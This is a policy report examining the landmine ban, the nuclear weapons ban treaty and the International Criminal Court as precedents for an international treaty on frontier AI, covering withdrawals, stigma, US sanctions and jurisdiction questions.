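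In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced exceptions to its policy so that it could give anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. On 2 December 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reversed Biden's policy and ordered a new one within 90 days. He wanted to lift the geographic limits, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

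American forces may have used mines again in March 2026. The Landmine Monitor's 2026 report cites visual evidence that they may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The suspected weapon, the Gator system, is of the mixed type that the United States tried to protect in Oslo. The White House has refused to comment.

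For more than two decades, the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines despite refusing to join the ban. Stigma may explain part of that restraint. But Clinton had called for a ban before the Ottawa Process began, and the United States had used few mines since 1991, so the treaty cannot explain all of it. The restraint also depended on who was president, and policy has reversed under each new administration since 2017. Ratifying the treaty would have made those reversals harder, though not impossible.

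Stigma seems to have had much less effect on other warring countries outside the treaty. Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine, and the Landmine Monitor's 2026 report found new use by Myanmar, Iran and North Korea.

### The withdrawals

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that their countries would leave the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines*. Finland gave formal notice on 10 July. Its foreign ministry's *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) cites defence needs in a worsening security environment.

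Withdrawal from the treaty takes effect six months after a country gives notice. According to the demining charity MAG, the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. No country had left the treaty before. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and its officials have said it might export some to allies, The National reported. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

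Ukraine was already at war, so a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the conflict ended. It instead suspended the treaty on 18 July 2025, according to Human Rights Watch. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the other parties rejected Ukraine's move at a meeting in Geneva, as Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports. The Landmine Monitor's 2026 report found that Ukraine had continued to use and produce anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed ones.

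All five states that withdrew border Russia or Belarus. They had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely, and they left after Russia, which had never accepted it, invaded Ukraine. Staying in the treaty would have meant giving up a weapon that their most likely enemy was using. A ban of this kind is weakest when a member expects to fight a country that hasn't joined. Ukraine's case suggests that stricter exit rules may not solve the problem, since a government fighting for its survival can break them.

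But a military threat doesn't always make a country leave the treaty. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, as have the great majority of members, and Lebanon joined during a conflict.

Eight months after leaving the landmine ban, Finland launched the Call for Control with Norway, and Estonia and Latvia signed it. These decisions are consistent, since signing the Call does not commit them to giving up a weapon. In treaty negotiations, though, other governments could reasonably ask Finland what it would do if Russia or another hostile non-party gained a military advantage from AI.

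### The conditions for success

Many people expected the Ottawa Process to be a one-off, as Human Rights Watch (2011) recalled, but it became the model for a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. In the Oslo Process, supportive governments again negotiated outside the CCW, and states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. CCW talks on the same weapons failed in November 2011. The method can therefore work more than once, but cluster munitions are similar to landmines, since unexploded bomblets also kill civilians long after a war. This makes the second success weaker evidence of whether the method would work for AI.

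Five conditions helped the landmine ban succeed, and they offer a test for frontier AI.

The prohibition was simple. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, apart from a small number kept for clearance training. Negotiators still argued about definitions, but they could usually answer requests for exceptions by pointing to the treaty's purpose.

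Anti-personnel mines had low military value for most states. A Pentagon report of May 1997 said that effective alternatives "should be feasible", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Lauds, but Thwarts, Diana's Call for Mine Ban*. American and South Korean commanders rejected this view for Korea, and five European governments have since changed their minds. A weapon's military value depends on who might attack, so it can rise after a treaty enters into force.

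The victims of landmines were visible. In 1997, the White House estimated that 100 million landmines were in place and threatened people in 64 countries every day. Diana, Princess of Wales, visited injured children in Bosnia and Angola, and her death just before the Oslo conference brought the negotiations far more press attention. Maslen and Herby found it troubling that so many civilians had to die before governments acted. They cited blinding laser weapons as evidence that states can sometimes act earlier, since governments had agreed in advance to prohibit their use and transfer.

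The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty, so it covered almost none of the major producers, as The Spokesman-Review noted at the time. But mines are easy to make, and many other countries produced or held them. The states that joined had large stocks of their own to destroy, and the ban could reduce the danger on their territory without help from the largest producers.

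Compliance was cheap for most members. They had to stop acquiring mines, destroy their stocks and file an annual report, and hardly any had to give up an industry that mattered to their economy. Clearing mined land costs far more, but affected countries can ask for extra time and foreign funding. Five donors provided 62 per cent of clearance funding in 2025.

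## What has the nuclear-ban treaty changed, given that no nuclear-armed state joined?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force on 22 January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) noted when the treaty's first Review Conference opened on 30 November 2026. Members of the landmine ban had mines to destroy, but no member of the nuclear ban has nuclear weapons, so the treaty can reduce arsenals only by influencing states that never joined. That makes it a harder test of stigma than the landmine ban, and probably a closer parallel to an AI treaty without the United States and China.

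### From Oslo to New York

The treaty grew out of an attempt to shift disarmament talks away from their usual subject, the balance between arsenals. In March 2013, Norway invited governments to Oslo to discuss what a nuclear explosion does to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France stayed away. They are the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, in which they promised to pursue disarmament and the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

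Two more conferences followed in 2014. At the end of the second, Austria issued a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons and to work to stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate them. The pledge eventually had the support of 127 states.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Conference in Oslo | More than 120 states attend |
| February 2014 | Conference in Nayarit, Mexico | 146 states attend; the chair calls for a binding instrument |
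| December 2014 | Conference in Vienna | 158 states attend, including the United States and Britain; Austria issues its pledge |
| August 2016 | UN working group in Geneva | Recommends negotiations, by 68 votes to 22 with 13 abstentions |
| December 2016 | UN General Assembly | Gives the mandate, by 113 votes to 35 with 13 abstentions |
| July 2017 | UN conference in New York | Adopts the treaty, by 122 votes to one with one abstention |

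The treaty would normally have been negotiated at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and had not produced a treaty since the 1990s. Instead, the General Assembly, which decides by vote, passed a resolution that opened the 2017 conference to every UN member and applied the Assembly's voting rules. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the mandate but could not block it.

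Canada had to host its own landmine conference, while supporters of the nuclear ban had the UN's building, staff and authority. But they also had to admit opponents, who could have come in large numbers and argued for a weaker text. Most opponents boycotted the talks instead. On the first day, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with diplomats from about 20 allied countries to explain why they were not taking part. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to negotiate, because its parliament insisted, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. Singapore abstained. Both countries have since signed the Call for Control.

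Few opponents took part in the negotiations, and the resulting text was strict. Members may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. They also may not let another state deploy them on their territory, or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. They must assist victims of nuclear use and testing, and clean up contaminated land under their control.

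The United States, Britain and France announced on the day the treaty was adopted that they would never join. They also denied that it could contribute to customary international law, as persistent objectors would to avoid being bound by a new customary rule.

### How stigma was supposed to work

Supporters did not expect the nuclear-armed states to sign. They thought a ban would turn nuclear weapons from a mark of power into something respectable governments do not keep. Voters in allied countries would ask why their governments relied on an outlawed weapon. Banks and pension funds would stop financing the companies that build it. Officials in the nuclear-armed states would find new warheads harder to justify, and one of those states might eventually give up its weapons and join.

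Campaigners pointed out that states had outlawed biological and chemical weapons before they finished destroying them, but Washington and Moscow helped write both of those treaties and joined them, which weakens the comparison. The nuclear ban also isn't the reason nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because the taboo against using them is much older than the treaty.

A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute attacks the humanitarian argument for the ban. A large nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone, but a government can also plan a demonstration strike or a limited battlefield strike. Supporters of the ban therefore have to show that even limited use would carry an unacceptable risk of escalation, or that deterrence is likely to fail. Governments that believe deterrence keeps them alive will feel little shame about relying on it until someone persuades them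 of one of these points.

### What has happened since 2017

The treaty has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). But at least 47 of the 122 states that voted for the text have not become parties. Growth has also slowed. Five states joined in the 14 months or so before February 2025, when the total was 73, and only two have joined since.

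The evidence that the treaty has changed investment is mixed. IKFF (2024), a Norwegian women's peace organisation, reports that in 2022 the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) listed 55 financial institutions that had completely stopped investing in nuclear weapons and 54 that had almost done so. Some of these decisions had little to do with the treaty. Norway's state pension fund, for example, began excluding producers in 2006, more than a decade before the treaty existed. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, is a better example of the treaty's influence. When it decided in 2018 to sell its holdings, one of its tests for excluding a product was whether a worldwide treaty aimed to eliminate it.

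The ban has therefore probably led some investors to sell their shares in companies that do nuclear weapons work. It is much less clear whether this has hurt the companies, since defence budgets pay for that work. A count of investors who left also doesn't show who bought their shares.

Parliaments have debated the treaty and mostly decided against it. In 2025, members of Norway's parliament proposed that the government join, noting that no NATO member had done so (Stortinget, 2025). *Norway's Nuclear Line* (Teige, 2026) reports that the same parliament rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by 141 votes to 24 on 3 November 2026. That vote is weaker evidence of opposition to the treaty than it may seem, because the proposal concerned weapons on Norwegian soil and the majority thought the country's existing peacetime restrictions were enough.

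Courts have had even less effect, and none appears to have limited an arsenal because of the ban. The Marshall Islands sued Britain, India and Pakistan at the International Court of Justice over their duty to negotiate disarmament. The court dismissed the cases in October 2016, before the treaty existed, because it found no dispute it could rule on.

The most important test of the treaty is whether it has reduced nuclear arsenals. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 15,000 in 2017 to a little over 12,000 now, mainly because the United States and Russia have dismantled warheads they had already retired, a process that began long before the ban. In April 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades (Lennon, 2026, *As warheads proliferate, decades old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve*).

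China has expanded its arsenal fastest, from 270 warheads in 2017 to at least 600 by January 2025, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in March 2021, two months after the ban entered into force. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said at the Review Conference that governments continued to improve and in some cases expand their arsenals (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026).

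Nothing the nuclear-armed governments have done suggests that the treaty slowed the growth of their arsenals. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rivalry between the United States and China explain their choices much better. Supporters could argue that arsenals would have grown even faster without the treaty, and nobody can rule that out.

The treaty's most plausible effect on the nuclear-armed states is on what they say. In June 2022, the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. Five months later, the G20 leaders declared in Bali that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible", and ICAN credited the treaty's members with helping to bring this about. The timing is consistent with that claim, but Russia's threats over Ukraine had also alarmed governments that rejected the ban, and China and India had their own reasons to oppose nuclear use. Russia made further threats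 after the declaration.

### Does the ban weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Critics say the ban could damage the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which, unlike the ban, the five recognised nuclear powers have joined. They worry that a second treaty gives frustrated governments an alternative and makes compromise harder. Japan's government thinks the ban could deepen the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Vì sao Nhật Bản quyết không dự hội nghị quốc tế*.

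Critics also raise a technical objection about inspections. The ban requires members to keep their existing safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but it does not require them to accept the stricter inspections that many NPT members have adopted voluntarily. Supporters reply that the NPT doesn't require those either.

They mainly answer that the NPT itself obliges its members to pursue disarmament negotiations, and that a ban is one way to do so. Members at the Review Conference affirmed that the two treaties complement each other, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Jiji Press reported that Nakamitsu takes the same view.

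The record since 2017 favours the supporters on this point. The NPT's last three review conferences all failed, but according to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, the latest deadlocked over Iran and those of 2015 and 2022 over other regional issues. The 2015 failure also predates the ban. No country has left the NPT because it preferred the ban. The ban may still have soured relations between the two camps, which would be hard to measure, but the nuclear-armed states were already quarrelling with other countries about their slow progress on disarmament.

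### Why the middle powers stayed out

Japan, South Korea, Canada and Norway rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence. The treaty forbids members to help or encourage anyone to possess such weapons, so these four countries could not easily join and keep that protection.

Japan is the hardest case for the theory of stigma, because it is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack and its survivors are among the treaty's best-known supporters. Its government signed a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in October 2013. But its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, refused to send even an observer to the treaty's Review Conference, saying that doing so "would send the wrong message", according to *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (Jiji Press, 2026). He said Japan needed extended deterrence, the American promise to defend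 it with nuclear weapons if necessary. Hiroshima's mayor, Kazumi Matsui, replied that the refusal was clearly contrary to the survivors' wishes. The government is also considering exceptions to its long-standing rule against making or possessing nuclear weapons or allowing them into the country.

Japan prefers an approach that includes the nuclear powers, and every year it proposes a UN resolution on disarmament. In December 2026, the General Assembly adopted it by 148 votes to six with 23 abstentions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the October committee vote, the United States abstained for the second year in a row, and China and Russia voted against. None of the three supported even this mild, non-binding resolution, which weakens the argument that working patiently with the nuclear powers would have been more effective than a ban.

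South Korea also stayed away from the Review Conference. Survivors' groups protested in Seoul by setting out empty chairs, according to HeadTopics' *원폭피해자 등 시민단체, '빈 의자'로 TPNW 평가회의 불참 규탄*. South Korea borders a nuclear-armed North Korea, which gives it the same reason to value American deterrence as it had to keep landmines.

Canada boycotted the negotiations in 2017, twenty years after it led the campaign against landmines. Its prime minister, Justin Trudeau, told parliament that it was "sort of useless" for countries without nuclear weapons to discuss disarmament among themselves. Canada worked instead on a treaty on the material used to make bombs. An American official could now use Trudeau's argument against Carney's plans for AI.

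Norway's change of position is the most striking. Espen Barth Eide was foreign minister when Norway hosted the Oslo conference in 2013. By 2015, under a different government, Norway voted against a resolution on the ethical duty to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway Said No to UN Resolution against Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Eide is foreign minister again, and in November 2026 he told parliament that joining the ban would conflict with Norway's commitments to NATO. Norway observed the treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023 but stayed away in 2025 and 2026, according to Teige's *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (2026). Eide said Norway stayed away in 2025 because of greater threats and the need for NATO unity.

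Norway still supports the humanitarian work. It was an early co-sponsor of a UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war and has promised to help pay for it, according to a ministerial letter published by the Storting. Like Japan, it was willing to discuss the effects of nuclear weapons but not to give up their protection.

American pressure also played a part, including an October 2016 letter urging NATO allies to vote against the negotiations. But Russia may have done more than Washington to keep European governments out. The war in Ukraine made the ban seem urgent to its members but dangerous to the allies they hoped to recruit. Germany had also sent observers to earlier meetings but declined this time. Its foreign office said this was because the war had shown nuclear deterrence to be indispensable, according to Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz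 teil*.

### The first Review Conference

South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, presided over the conference, scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York. When the conference opened, members were still working on an outcome document to guide the next five years.

The most concrete proposal was a trust fund for victims and contaminated land, which Kazakhstan and Kiribati have promoted. Kazakhstan closed its Soviet-era test site 35 years ago, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*. Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, and a committee would first have to negotiate rules for a later meeting to adopt. If governments pay into it, the fund could become the treaty's clearest practical achievement, and it would not need any nuclear-armed state to cooperate.

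Members also discussed how to verify disarmament. For now, they are designing checks for warheads that belong entirely to non-parties.

### Why AI might go the same way

The nuclear ban had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Its supporters could point to two destroyed cities and the testimony of survivors, and they had a UN mandate and 122 votes. The nuclear-armed states still refused to join and kept modernising their weapons. An AI treaty would ask the United States and China to limit a technology that also makes a great deal of money, because of dangers that many people still consider speculative.

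Financial pressure might work better on AI companies than on weapons makers. A company that builds missiles can survive on contracts from one government, but OpenAI and Anthropic need investors and paying customers in many countries. Losing access to several large markets could seriously harm them, even though a pension fund selling its shares would have little effect. The nuclear ban provides no evidence about the effect of losing market access, because it has no trade measures against countries that haven't joined.

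The treaty offers more evidence on how allies behave. Eleven of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control belong to NATO, and none of the eleven has joined the nuclear ban. If Washington came to treat frontier AI as part of the protection it gives its allies, many of the Call's signatories would face the choice Norway faced after Oslo.

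## How does the International Criminal Court operate against the opposition of great powers?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, has 125 members, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined. The statute lets the court prosecute citizens of countries that never joined, whereas the landmine and nuclear weapons bans restrict only their members. The United States has tolerated both bans, but in October 2026 it imposed sanctions on the entire court.

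### The vote in Rome

Governments negotiated the treaty in Rome in June and July 1998. The hardest question was whom the court could try. In *Preconditions to the Exercise of Jurisdiction*, the German diplomat Hans-Peter Kaul describes three camps. The like-minded group, which included Canada, Norway, Germany and South Africa, wanted a strong and independent court. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council wanted the Council to control which cases reached the court. The states most protective of their sovereignty, including India, Mexico, Indonesia and Japan, preferred a weak court.

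Most of the like-minded group wanted any country that joined the court to be able to hand over a suspect it caught, whatever his nationality and wherever the crime took place. David Scheffer, who led the US delegation, insisted that the court should be able to try a suspect only if his own government had ratified the treaty. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported from Rome that he had warned that the United States would otherwise "actively oppose this Court".

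South Korea proposed a middle position, under which the court could act if any one of four states had joined: the state where the crime happened, the suspect's state, the victim's state or the state holding the suspect. The final text kept only the first two. The ruler of a non-member state who commits crimes at home can therefore usually visit member states without fear of the court. According to Kaul, many like-minded governments thought this restriction left the court too weak.

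The group accepted several other compromises to keep hesitant governments on board:

- **Judges check the prosecutor.** The prosecutor can open an investigation on their own initiative, but only if a panel of judges authorises it.
- **The Security Council can pause a case.** A pause lasts 12 months and the Council can renew it. It takes a Council resolution, so one permanent member cannot block a case alone.
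- **National courts come first.** The ICC can take a case only if the countries with jurisdiction are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely.
- **New members could delay part of their obligations.** They could reject the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by their own nationals or on their own territory for seven years, which helped win over France.
- **Aggression was left for later.** When members finally agreed rules on it, they exempted the nationals of non-parties, except where the Security Council refers a case.

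On the last night of the Rome conference, India and the United States proposed amendments. Norway moved not to consider them, and won by wide margins. The United States then called for a vote on the whole treaty and lost 120 to seven, with 21 abstentions. The vote was unrecorded, but the American Society of International Law's *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court* names the other opponents as China, Libya, Iraq, Israel, Qatar and Yemen. Nearly all of America's allies voted in favour (Human Rights Watch, 1998).

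The treaty entered into force on 1 July 2002, after 60 states had ratified it. Japan did not sign, but it joined in 2007 and is now the court's largest financial contributor. Its case suggests that a middle power that is cautious at first may join once an institution exists.

### What Article 12 allows

Suppose that someone accuses an American soldier of murdering prisoners in Afghanistan, which joined the court in 2003. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, the case would go through four stages:

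1. The alleged act must be a crime under the treaty, committed after the treaty took effect for Afghanistan.
2. A member state must refer the situation to the prosecutor, or the prosecutor must get the judges' permission to investigate.
3. Article 12 then requires that either the state where the crime happened or the suspect's own state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Afghanistan has, so it does not matter that the United States hasn't.
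4. The court must leave the case to the United States if American authorities are genuinely investigating or prosecuting it.

The Security Council can also refer a situation to the court, and Article 12's test then doesn't apply. A referral lets the court prosecute crimes committed by a non-party's citizens in their own country, but any of the five permanent members can veto it.

The United States argued that Article 12 in effect bound non-parties. RFE/RL reported in July 1998 that the State Department's spokesman had called the court's power over the nationals of non-parties unprecedented in international law. An American government background paper, *International Criminal Court, Rome Statute*, argued that the rule was also perverse, because a state could stay outside the treaty and beyond the court's reach, while another non-party that sent peacekeepers to a member's territory would expose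 them to prosecution.

The reply starts from ordinary criminal law. A foreigner who commits murder in Afghanistan is already subject to Afghan courts, whether or not his government consents. By joining the ICC, Afghanistan lets an international court use a power that Afghanistan already had. The United States acquires no duties. Scharf (2001) pointed out that, as a non-party, it would not have to provide evidence or surrender a suspect.

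This answers the narrow legal objection fairly well. It is less convincing for countries that have already agreed not to prosecute American troops themselves, since it is debatable whether a government can give the court a power it has signed away. When the court tries a president or a general for carrying out official policy, it also judges that policy, whether or not the state is formally a party to the case, so a government with no obligations under the treaty can still lose a great deal from it.

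### From aid cuts to uneasy cooperation

President Clinton signed the Rome Statute on 31 December 2000, and George W. Bush renounced the signature in 2002. That August, he signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which critics called the Hague Invasion Act. It restricted cooperation with the court and authorised the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans detained by the court.

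The act also barred military aid to many of the court's members unless they signed an agreement not to surrender Americans to it. Article 98 of the Rome Statute stops the court from demanding a surrender that would breach certain agreements of this kind, though lawyers dispute whether it covers the American ones. The United States eventually signed about 100 of these agreements. In July 2003 it suspended military aid to 35 countries that had refused, and Congress later threatened to cut economic aid as well. The act exempted NATO members and other major allies, including Japan and South Korea, from the military aid cuts.

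The cuts also hurt the United States. American commanders told Congress that they were losing contact with armed forces in Latin America and that China was taking their place. Congress had dropped the military aid penalties by early 2008. Many poorer countries had signed by then, but the court had survived and kept gaining members.

The United States also found the court useful. In March 2005 the Security Council referred the conflict in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the ICC, which could not otherwise have acted because Sudan was not a member. The United States and China could each have vetoed the resolution, but both abstained. The resolution protected personnel from other non-member states serving on authorised missions in Sudan, which met one of the main American concerns. In 2023 the Biden administration shared evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine with the court, according to JNS's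 *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026).

This cooperation depended on whom the court was investigating. In 2020, the court's judges authorised an investigation that covered American forces in Afghanistan, and the Trump administration then imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and a senior colleague. Joe Biden lifted them in April 2021. Later that year, a new prosecutor said he would focus on the Taliban and Islamic State and give the allegations against Americans lower priority. He cited limited resources, though American pressure may well have influenced him.

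### The sanctions since 2025

Trump authorised new sanctions on 6 February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister over the war in Gaza. Israel is not a member of the court, but Palestine is, so the court claims jurisdiction over alleged crimes on Palestinian territory. By the end of November 2026, 13 current and former staff were under sanctions (Associated Press, *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*). They include the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane, whom Russia had already sanctioned (Shelton, 2026, *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*).

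The sanctions freeze any assets the officials have in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them. Foreign companies often comply, because they could otherwise lose access to the American banking system. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* reports that the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost told NPR that card issuers had cancelled her Dutch and Canadian credit cards. ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele* relays two other accounts from The Times. The Slovenian judge Beti Hohler said her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts were blocked or cancelled overnight, and her Georgian colleague Gocha Lordkipanidze cannot send money home to pay someone who helps a relative in need.

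In July 2026, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced a campaign to dismantle the court "brick by brick, if necessary". The measures under consideration included diplomatic pressure on countries that benefit from American military protection, according to the Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail*. On 9 October the State Department put the court itself on its sanctions list.

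A temporary licence lets the court's American suppliers continue or wind down their business with it until 7 April 2027. The State Department has said it may adjust this licence depending on whether the court's members make progress on American concerns, according to Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026). A separate licence covers some telecommunications and business software. Cybernews reports that the lawyer Peter Harrell thinks this second licence is meant to avoid giving Europeans another reason to abandon American technology. If he is right, Washington also risks losing European customers for its technology companies when it uses them to put pressure on others.

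The court has tried to prepare for the deadline. It replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product, after its former prosecutor, Karim Khan, reported losing access to his Microsoft email when he came under sanctions. Microsoft denied cutting him off. The court has also paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries early and ended a contract with a French insurer, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. Japan also paid its annual contribution early.

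Banking will be harder to replace. Diplomats have discussed asking the European Central Bank to handle the court's money. Campaigners also want the EU to use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. But IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) points out that a Dutch bank may prefer a European fine to losing its American business. The sanctions have already affected people beyond the court's staff. A medical project for victims is more than a year late because a partner organisation withdrew over the sanctions.

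The court's members disagree about how to respond. Canada, Japan, Britain, the Netherlands and four other governments issued a joint statement supporting the court. But diplomats have circulated ideas for limiting its jurisdiction, exempting soldiers on international missions and ending its power to prosecute sitting heads of state. The United States wants the court to try only nationals of member states, a limit it failed to win in Rome. Three diplomats told Reuters that no concrete proposal to amend the treaty existed and that members were unlikely to grant blanket immunity to nationals of non-member states, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*.

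China and Russia have given the United States some support against the ICC. At a three-way summit, the countries' leaders adopted a declaration that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). Rival great powers can evidently agree that an institution they don't control should have less power over them.

### Whom the court has caught

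The court has no police force. By the end of 2025 it had issued about 60 public arrest warrants, and a little over 20 suspects had come into its custody. It had convicted ten people of war crimes or crimes against humanity, and appeal judges had overturned one of those convictions. All ten came from armed groups in Africa. No American, Russian or Chinese national has stood trial there.

The case of Omar al-Bashir shows how little a warrant can do without cooperation from states. The court first ordered his arrest in 2009, when he was president of Sudan. He then visited several member states, including Chad, South Africa and Jordan, and none arrested him. Judges can report an uncooperative member to the other members or, in a case the Security Council referred, to the Council. The Council took no meaningful action over Bashir.

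Vladimir Putin has been under an ICC warrant since March 2023 for the alleged deportation of Ukrainian children. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that year, so the warrant has constrained him somewhat. But Mongolia, a member of the court, received him in 2024 without arresting him, and Tajikistan has twice failed to arrest him. Hungary welcomed Benjamin Netanyahu, who is also under an ICC warrant, in April 2025.

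The court did bring Rodrigo Duterte to trial. As president of the Philippines, he took his country out of the court in 2019 while the court was examining killings in his war on drugs, but withdrawal doesn't cancel jurisdiction over earlier crimes. In March 2025 a later government, which had fallen out with his family, arrested him and sent him to The Hague, where his trial opened on 30 November 2026. The Philippines was no longer a member, but it had custody of him and was willing to hand him over.

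Seven countries have decided to leave the court in the past year: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (Nauru) and Tajikistan. American pressure does not explain all of these decisions. The military governments of Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali accused the court of neocolonialism, and Tajikistan had just failed to arrest Putin. Chad is the clearest case of American influence. Its foreign minister said an American official had asked the country on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and Chad announced its departure four days later (Quell, 2026, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*).

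Hungary decided to leave in 2025, but its parliament voted to stay after a change of government. Ukraine joined in 2025. The court has kept most of its members so far, though the full sanctions have yet to take effect. It also has problems of its own making. In July 2026, its members removed Khan as prosecutor for serious misconduct.

### What an AI treaty could copy

Article 12 is a useful precedent for applying an AI treaty to American-owned data centres on members' territory. Members could also define an offence for individuals, such as knowingly training a prohibited model, and let a shared body investigate it.

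But territory also limits this power. In 2020 the ICC's prosecutor declined to open an investigation into China's treatment of the Uyghurs, mainly because most of the alleged crimes had taken place inside China. Training a model in Texas or Beijing would normally fall outside an AI treaty for the same reason.

The court has extended its jurisdiction to a crime that began in a non-member state. Myanmar is not a member, but Bangladesh is, and in 2018 judges decided that the court could examine the deportation of Rohingya people because the crime was completed when they crossed the border into Bangladesh. Members of an AI treaty might similarly claim jurisdiction when a model trained abroad causes harm on their territory. That could help them punish a reckless developer, but only after the dangerous model had been built.

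Enforcement might be easier against companies than against presidents. Putin can avoid countries that might arrest him, while a company that sells worldwide usually has offices, staff and bank accounts in many countries. A member could fine the company's local subsidiary without arresting anyone. This works only if the company does enough business there for a fine to matter, and if the member's government is willing to anger the US government. Members would find it about as hard to penalize a laboratory that works only for its own country's military as to arrest Putin.

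An AI institution would probably depend even more on American suppliers than the court does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews. Inspectors could run their own computers and use European software, and they would be wise to set this up before opening an investigation. But it would be harder to replace access to the frontier models they were supposed to test. American export controls interrupted that access in June 2026 and could do so again.

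The legal scholar Benjamin Thorne thinks the American administration may see the ICC as an "institutional pilot", according to Anderson (2026). If sanctions force the court's members to narrow its jurisdiction, the United States would have good reason to use them against an AI inspectorate that penalised American companies. Canada, Japan and the Netherlands belong to the court and have until 7 April 2027 to decide how much to concede.

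## Can campaigns do for an AI treaty what they did for earlier ones?

The landmine ban, the nuclear ban and the International Criminal Court each had a coalition of campaign groups working alongside the governments that wanted a treaty. Several campaigns are now trying to do the same for frontier AI. They have won over a fair number of lawmakers, and some heads of AI companies support part of what they want, but they still have no treaty negotiations to join.

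### Inside the earlier negotiations

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. Some of them worked in mined countries and could supply evidence that governments lacked. In 1991, for example, Human Rights Watch's Asian division and Physicians for Human Rights estimated that one Cambodian in 236 was an amputee. By 1997 the campaign had about 1,000 member groups in some 60 countries, which meant that many governments heard the same demand from their own citizens.

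The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) wrote its own draft treaty and published lists of the states that supported a ban. Diplomats had kept campaigners out of most working sessions at the earlier talks in Geneva, but in Oslo the ICBL could speak as an observer, and Canada put campaigners on its delegation. The campaign most clearly influenced Article 6, which requires members to help care for mine survivors if they can. Early drafts didn't include this duty. Survivors in the campaign lobbied for it, and the landmine ban became the first weapons treaty to include one.

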